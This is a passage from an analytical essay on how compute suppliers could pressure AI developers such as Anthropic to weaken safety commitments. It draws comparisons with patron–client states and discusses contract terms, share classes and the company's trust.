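A developer can sue a supplier that breaks its contract, whereas no court could have ordered the United States to keep defending Taiwan. Open pressure from a supplier is therefore less likely to work. But this protection ends with the contract, and it doesn't cover capacity the developer has yet to buy.

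Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX show how much the terms matter. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the June terms let either side give 90 days' notice of termination after the first three months. By October, amended agreements had moved the earliest date for notice to January 2027 for one contract and March for the other. Anthropic gained several months of protection by negotiating, though it also agreed to spend far more.

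SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other users for the capacity if Anthropic left. That would make a threat by SpaceX to cancel more believable. But SpaceX said this to explain why it didn't have to publish the contracts, so it had a reason to play down its need for Anthropic. By November, more than half of SpaceX's revenue came from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

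Courts enforce the developer's obligations too. Anthropic has to keep making its minimum payments even if it comes to distrust a supplier, whereas a government can usually leave an alliance without paying for the remaining term.

Having several compute suppliers also makes a developer less likely to weaken its safety commitments. Some client states had more than one patron, as Pakistan did with the United States and China, but rival powers often object to sharing a client. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic, and each knows that the other does.

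But using several suppliers doesn't make them interchangeable. BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the big partnerships, argues that developers build their models and software around particular chips, and that moving the work to other chips takes a lot of engineering and may reduce performance. That casts more doubt on Anthropic's claim to manage its chips as a single pool, at least for large training runs.

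### Owners, rivals and hosts

A supplier that owns part of its client has more to lose from a dispute, but also more reason to care about the client's decisions. Part-ownership could therefore either increase or reduce the erosion of the client's safety commitments.

A supplier that competes with a developer has little reason to demand that the developer release its models sooner, but the supplier's own strong models put the developer under pressure to keep up. Google's Gemini models may weaken Anthropic's safety commitments more than Google's contracts do, and the pressure from Gemini would exist even if Anthropic rented nothing from Google.

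A developer also risks ceasing to exist as a separate organization, whereas a patron state may overthrow a client's government but rarely absorbs the whole country. A larger company can buy a developer or hire away its staff, as Microsoft offered to do with OpenAI's in 2023, and could then replace the developer's safety policy with its own. This makes safety commitments more likely to erode, because the threat is more serious and the developer may not survive to restore what it gave up.

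Anthropic's founders hold enough votes to make an unwanted purchase of the company unlikely, but they can't stop employees from leaving. If a developer's researchers would follow its chief executive to a supplier, the developer is in a weak position whatever its share structure.

Finally, a developer keeps its most valuable property on its supplier's machines. The closest equivalent for a state might be storing its gold in its patron's vaults. Contracts and internal controls normally stop a cloud company from looking at customers' data, so storing Claude on its machines doesn't by itself let Amazon use it.

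The risk is greater when the supplier also has legal rights to the model. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India shows how such rights can let a supplier bypass a safety review. BCLP notes that Anthropic hasn't given Amazon rights comparable to those OpenAI gave Microsoft, so Anthropic is probably less exposed to such a bypass than OpenAI is.

A supplier can also cause a commitment to fail by accident. Developers promise to protect their models from theft, but they rely partly on their supplier's security. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that the usual protections, combined with good security by the customer, would probably stop opportunistic attackers but not persistent, well-resourced experts. Spies could therefore steal a model through a weakness at the supplier, even if both companies wanted to keep the developer's commitment.

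### Governments, voters and boards

No government had authority over both the United States and Taiwan, but Anthropic and its suppliers are all subject to American law. Officials can therefore put pressure on a developer through its suppliers, as the Pentagon dispute showed. They can also protect it. For example, they could use competition law to limit the partnerships that give suppliers the most influence.

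Tan and Thelen explain why cloud companies may be reluctant to resist a government. Earlier internet companies could move operations to countries with friendlier rules, but huge data centres tie cloud companies to one place. They have responded by building closer relations with the state, which supports their expansion at home. A supplier that needs permits and electricity for its next data centre has a lot to lose by defending a client against the government.

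Governments also affect how much leverage suppliers have. Palihapitiya assumed that newly elected Democratic governors might slow data centre construction. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned to pause approvals of new data centres. A pause might be justified, but it would make SpaceX's existing data centres harder to replace. Whether government involvement makes erosion more likely therefore depends on what officials want, and sometimes on policies unrelated to AI safety.

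South Korea under Park, Taiwan in the 1970s and Pakistan under Zia all had authoritarian governments. Their leaders still had to consider the army and other powerful supporters, but voter support can't explain why Pakistan resisted pressure for so long. These cases are therefore not evidence that voters make states better at resisting pressure than companies, whose boards can change a safety policy in an afternoon.

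Employees and customers can play a similar role for a developer, as some of Anthropic's investors recognised during the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic's independent trust is another check, but perhaps a weak one. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which he thinks looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

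A safety commitment is probably easier to weaken than an important national policy. Anthropic revised its scaling policy four times between April and July 2026 without any supplier having to ask. But a safety commitment is also easy to restore. Taiwan couldn't quickly rebuild its nuclear programme after American specialists had dismantled it, whereas a developer could bring back an old promise at its next board meeting, though it couldn't undo the release of a model that people had already downloaded.

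### A theory made for companies

These differences make a good case for replacing the state comparison with a theory about companies. The best known is resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that organisations need outside resources to survive, and that whoever controls those resources can influence what the organisation does.

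Pfeffer and Salancik argued that an organisation depends more on a supplier the more important the resource is, the more control the supplier has over who gets it, and the fewer alternatives there are. They also argued that an organisation is more likely to comply with a demand when, among other conditions, the supplier can see whether it has complied, the organisation controls nothing the supplier badly needs, and the demand doesn't conflict with those of other groups the organisation depends on.

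Pfeffer and Salancik's theory fits AI developers well. It builds on Emerson's work on power and dependence, so it shares its main idea with the definition of dependence used for client states. Two of its conditions also closely match patterns in the state cases. Taiwan kept its promises better when American officials could check them, and Pakistan could refuse more safely when the United States needed it.

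The condition about conflicting demands is easier to see with AI developers than in the state cases. A developer depends on its researchers and customers as well as its chips. If a supplier demanded a concession that would make many researchers resign, giving in could harm the developer more than refusing. This helps explain Anthropic's position in the Pentagon dispute better than any comparison with Taiwan does.

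The state record still adds evidence about how often clients comply. Pfeffer and Salancik identify conditions that make compliance more likely, but they don't give a rate for a typical demand. Elias could estimate one because governments had recorded hundreds of private requests and their outcomes. Companies rarely publish such records.

Pfeffer and Salancik's list omits assurance, meaning whether the client can expect continued support if it gives way. Assurance seems to have mattered for South Korea and West Germany. A developer might reasonably refuse to weaken a safety commitment if it thought the supplier would take the chips back anyway.

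Resource dependence theory is therefore better for judging whether a supplier has leverage over a developer, but the record of client states is better evidence of what happens when a patron uses it. That could change if more disputes between developers and suppliers go to court, as Musk's lawsuit did, and their private messages become public.

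## How a client keeps room for its own policy

Dependent states have tried to regain freedom of action in four main ways. They have looked for a second patron, built their own supply, made their loss harmful to the patron, or set domestic limits on their leaders so that they couldn't give in even if they wanted to. An AI developer can attempt a version of each. Nobody seems to have counted how often these strategies work across many clients, so the evidence comes from single cases, where success was usually partial and slow.

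### Egypt's change of patron

After Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula in 1967, Egypt relied on the Soviet Union for almost all its weapons and for thousands of military advisers. President Anwar Sadat wanted the Sinai back, by war if necessary. The Soviet Union was slow to send the weapons he asked for, and in May 1972 it joined the United States in calling for military calm in the Middle East. That July Sadat ordered most of the Soviet military personnel to leave, perhaps 15,000 people or more. (Some historians think Moscow had already agreed to withdraw many of them.)

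Sadat had no second patron ready when he expelled the Soviet military advisers in 1972. The United States had promised him nothing, and Kissinger reportedly wondered why he hadn't asked for something first. But the Soviet Union didn't want to lose its most important Arab client, and over the next year it sent Egypt more weapons. Egypt used them to attack Israel in October 1973.

Egypt took until the end of the decade to change patrons fully. American mediation got Israel to withdraw from parts of the Sinai after the war, and Sadat cancelled Egypt's friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1976. Egypt then ran short of spare parts for its Soviet aircraft and had to get some from China. Large American arms deliveries came only with the peace treaty with Israel in 1979.

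Egypt recovered the Sinai and gained a richer patron, but remained a client. In 2013, after the Egyptian army overthrew President Mohamed Morsi, the United States held back some aircraft and tank parts. Egypt then bought more weapons from France and Russia.

### When a patron withholds support

*The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, examines what clients do when a patron stops supplying weapons. It covers Iraq from 1958 to 1982 and Pakistan from 1947 to 1981. The theory is that a client's response depends on whether it has another viable source of weapons, and on whether it believes the patron is committed to its security or is only a fair-weather friend. Together these produce four responses, which most naturally pair up like this:

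| | Client thinks the patron is committed | Client thinks the patron is a fair-weather friend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has another source | Bargaining | Diversification |
| Has no other source | Acquiescence | Endurance |

Iraq and Pakistan behaved much as the theory predicts, but two countries are too few to establish a success rate. Egypt fits less well. In 1972 Sadat distrusted the Soviet Union and had no good alternative, so the theory predicts that he would endure the shortage. Instead he expelled the Soviet advisers and got more weapons. A client can apparently bargain without an alternative if its patron thinks it might find one. Caspersen and Gueudet cite a similar finding about Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, which had some success when it pretended to look for a replacement for Russia.

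If the theory also holds for companies, a developer with no alternative is more likely to give way to a supplier it trusts than to one it distrusts. That is plausible because the developer can expect a trusted supplier to keep its side of the bargain. A close partner may therefore be a bigger risk to a safety commitment than an openly hostile rival.

Caspersen and Gueudet distinguish three kinds of crisis, in which the patron abandons the client, reduces its support, or forces it to compromise. The client can look for other supporters, work through the patron's domestic politics, or make its compliance harder to enforce. They compare Republika Srpska after the Dayton agreement with Nagorno Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region that broke away from Azerbaijan. Armenia, its patron, had failed to protect it in a 2020 war.

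Seeking support elsewhere did little for Republika Srpska. It opened offices in Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States, but had so little money for them that its foreign minister asked local companies for donations. Nagorno Karabakh did find a new protector in Russia, which sent 2,000 peacekeepers. The territory made Russian an official language to please Moscow. But Russia gained a say over who could enter, and when Azerbaijan attacked in September 2023, the peacekeepers did not intervene and the Armenian population fled.

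Obstruction backfired for Republika Srpska. In early 1996 its officials disrupted the handover of Serb-held parts of Sarajevo by spreading alarm and organising a mass departure of Serbs. Within months, after its leader Radovan Karadžić had also publicly attacked Serbia's president, Serbia helped to have Karadžić replaced. Nagorno Karabakh's leaders had more success working within the politics of their patron, Armenia. In 1998 they ousted an Armenian leader who was considering a peace settlement they had rejected.

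Caspersen and Gueudet conclude that both clients ended up less subordinate to their patrons. This seems right for Republika Srpska, although mainly because Serbia grew weaker and foreign aid came with its own conditions. Nagorno Karabakh's gain lasted less than three years. Both clients were also unusually isolated. Few governments would deal with them directly, whereas any company with spare chips can sell to an AI developer.

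### Several suppliers

Another compute supplier is the closest equivalent to a second patron, and Anthropic already has roughly three to four effective suppliers. Having several helps only if they don't act together. An agreement between Amazon, Google and Microsoft to withhold chips until Anthropic changed its safety policy would very likely break American competition law. Their interests also differ, because Google sells a leading rival to Claude and Amazon's largest stake in AI is its holding in Anthropic. A government order could still make them act together.

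A more ordinary danger is that one supplier cuts back while the others have no spare capacity. Patience, a technology analyst, reports a November 2026 survey in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Google's Gemini. A developer that already has to limit its customers' usage has little spare compute to make up for a cut.

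Extra suppliers also cost money. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second, partly because of its short-term purchases.

The suppliers with the least reason to interfere in safety policy may also be the least reliable. Lambda and Nscale are smaller companies that rent out chips, and neither sells a leading model of its own. But according to Patience, Lambda missed a deadline for securing a data centre lease, so Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with it. Up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find. The two contracts make up almost 9 percent of Anthropic's commitments.

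Timing is also a problem, as it was for Egypt. If SpaceX gave notice as early as possible, Anthropic would lose part of SpaceX's capacity by early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly a quarter of the total, either depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or can still be terminated. Much of the capacity under these commitments will probably arrive too late to replace SpaceX's, since Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that sum after September 2027.

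### Building its own supply

Israel tried to make its own fighter aircraft after France's arms embargo of 1967 showed the risk of relying on one seller. By the 1980s its engineers were developing a jet called the Lavi. But American aid paid for much of the work and the engine was American, so Israel still depended on another country, now for money and an engine rather than a finished aircraft. The United States turned against the project, and the Israeli cabinet cancelled it in 1987.

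Anthropic's own data centres have a similar weakness. Anthropic rents its chips, buildings and power (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, equal to about 5 percent of its compute bill.

Dedicated sites still have some value. A landlord that only owns a building doesn't resell Claude or compete with it, so it has little reason to care when Anthropic releases a model. But if Broadcom leases Anthropic the chips inside, Broadcom still has leverage.

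Buying everything outright would be very expensive. Industry estimates in 2025 put a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity at around $50 billion, mostly for chips. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and the private share sale alongside it. At that price, the whole sum would buy a little over two gigawatts, compared with the five in Anthropic's deal with Google and Broadcom. Anthropic would still need TSMC to make the chips.

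### Becoming costly to lose

Clients such as Pakistan in the 1980s kept their freedom because the patron needed them. Anthropic is in this position with SpaceX. An unnamed customer provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Cape Fear Advisors cite a Bloomberg report that the customer was Anthropic. Developers' promises to pay also help data centre companies borrow, so a break between a developer and its supplier would hurt those companies' lenders too.

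A developer can also find allies inside a supplier, as Nagorno Karabakh's leaders did inside Armenia. For example, the staff who sell Claude to Amazon's cloud customers would probably oppose cutting off Anthropic.

A developer that follows this strategy becomes valuable to its suppliers by buying more compute and selling more AI, and both make a long pause more expensive. A supplier that relies heavily on one developer also has more reason to seek control over it, as Microsoft did when it feared becoming IBM. Being valuable to its suppliers therefore protects a developer well against a cutoff, but poorly against pressure to keep growing.

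### Contract terms for a safety pause

A developer that stops using its chips because of a safety concern could ask its suppliers to suspend the minimum payments. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon have some adjustments and exceptions, as Zinner notes, but nothing public suggests that a safety pause is one of them.

Natural gas buyers often have to pay for a minimum quantity whether or not they take it, but many contracts let them collect later the gas they paid for and didn't take. A compute contract could similarly let the developer use the capacity later, postpone payment, or both.

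Suppose Anthropic could postpone three months of its minimum payments to the three cloud companies, or about $8.6 billion based on yearly averages. If it paid a year later with 9 percent interest, the normal rate on Broadcom's notes, the delay would cost it about $770 million. The suppliers would get all their money, though they would take on some risk that Anthropic couldn't pay.

A supplier might accept this more readily while compute is scarce, because it could rent the idle chips to someone else. But the developer would then need the right to get the chips back, or a three-month pause could turn into a permanent loss of capacity.

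The clause would also need to define a safety pause, or a developer with falling sales could invent a safety problem to avoid paying its bills. An outside panel could check whether a pause was justified, but a supplier that helped choose the panel would gain a say in that decision. A body with no financial stake in either company would be better.

Suspending the minimums wouldn't replace the revenue the developer loses by withdrawing a model, so the clause would help most during a short pause. It should also cover financing that depends on sales. For instance, Google's revenue targets could exclude the months of a pause.

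### Binding the leaders

A client can sometimes resist pressure because its leaders lack the power to give in. The Philippine constitution of 1987 banned foreign military bases after 1991 unless the Senate approved a new treaty. President Corazon Aquino wanted to let the United States keep its naval base at Subic Bay, so putting more pressure on her wouldn't have helped. The Senate voted 12 to 11 against the treaty, and the US navy left in 1992.

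The Philippines was less protected after American forces left their bases there. The end of the Cold War had made the risk look small, but in 2014, during a dispute with China, the government agreed to let American forces use Philippine bases again.

Anthropic has tried to bind its leaders by dividing votes among five classes of shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and Anthropic's registration statement explain what each can do:

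| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
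| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, so the founders can fill those three by themselves if most of them agree. If they can't agree, their share of the vote is divided in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

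The trust elects the other four directors. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

But the trust's majority depends on one seat it may not control. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, a board committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat and let employees decide. The same applies if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. The trust can therefore be sure of only three of the seven seats, which fits Mowshowitz's view that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

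### What the votes protect

These rules protect Anthropic from a takeover by its suppliers. If Amazon wanted directors who would release models faster, it couldn't vote for them, and buying more Class N shares wouldn't give it any votes. If it sold its shares to an unrelated investor, the shares would become voting Class A shares, but the founders would still hold their 50.1 percent.

The ban on supplier votes matters less today than it seems to. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic's stock. If their shares had ordinary votes, they would have about 14 percent of the general vote, because all ordinary shares together get only 49.9 percent. The ban will matter more if the founders' share disappears, because a 28 percent block could then strongly influence three board seats, though the trust would still elect the other four directors.

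The trust may also make it harder for a supplier to obtain an unreleased model. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a blog post by loops (2026), notes that before the public offering, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of any transfer of a sufficiently capable model. If that rule still applies, the trust's directors would have a chance to object to a test like Microsoft's in India.

But a supplier doesn't need voting rights to withhold compute. If SpaceX cancelled its contracts, the founders and the trust would keep all their powers over the company, but the company would have fewer chips.

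The voting rules also don't commit Anthropic to any particular safety policy. They leave the founders and the trust free either to resist a supplier or to give way. The Philippine constitution, by contrast, named the bases and set conditions for keeping them. Anthropic's equivalent would be a rule against releasing a model that had failed certain tests unless the trust agreed.

Even a board with clear authority can lose control. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's failed attempt to remove Altman. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if it tried to stop a release that most of the staff supported.

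### A checklist for reading a compute contract

The headline price of a new compute deal reveals little about the supplier's leverage. These questions are more useful:

1. **How much of the capacity is running now?** Future capacity can't replace a supplier that leaves this year.
2. **Who can end the contract, and how quickly?** Compare the notice period with the time it would take to find and set up a replacement.
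3. **What does the developer owe during a safety pause?** Look for a right to postpone payments and a guarantee that it will get the chips back.
4. **Does any financing depend on growth?** Revenue targets can punish a delay even if the supplier has no opinion about safety.
5. **What can the supplier do with the models?** A right to use or copy an unreleased model lets it bypass the developer's tests.
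6. **Does the supplier have to be consulted?** Check which decisions this covers and whether it can block any of them.
7. **Who gets new chips first?** A supplier can apply pressure through its waiting list without breaking the contract.
8. **What has the developer blacked out?** Rijo found that Anthropic's published contracts omit chip prices, for example. Google's revenue targets are missing too, so a reader can't tell how easily a pause would cause Anthropic to miss them.
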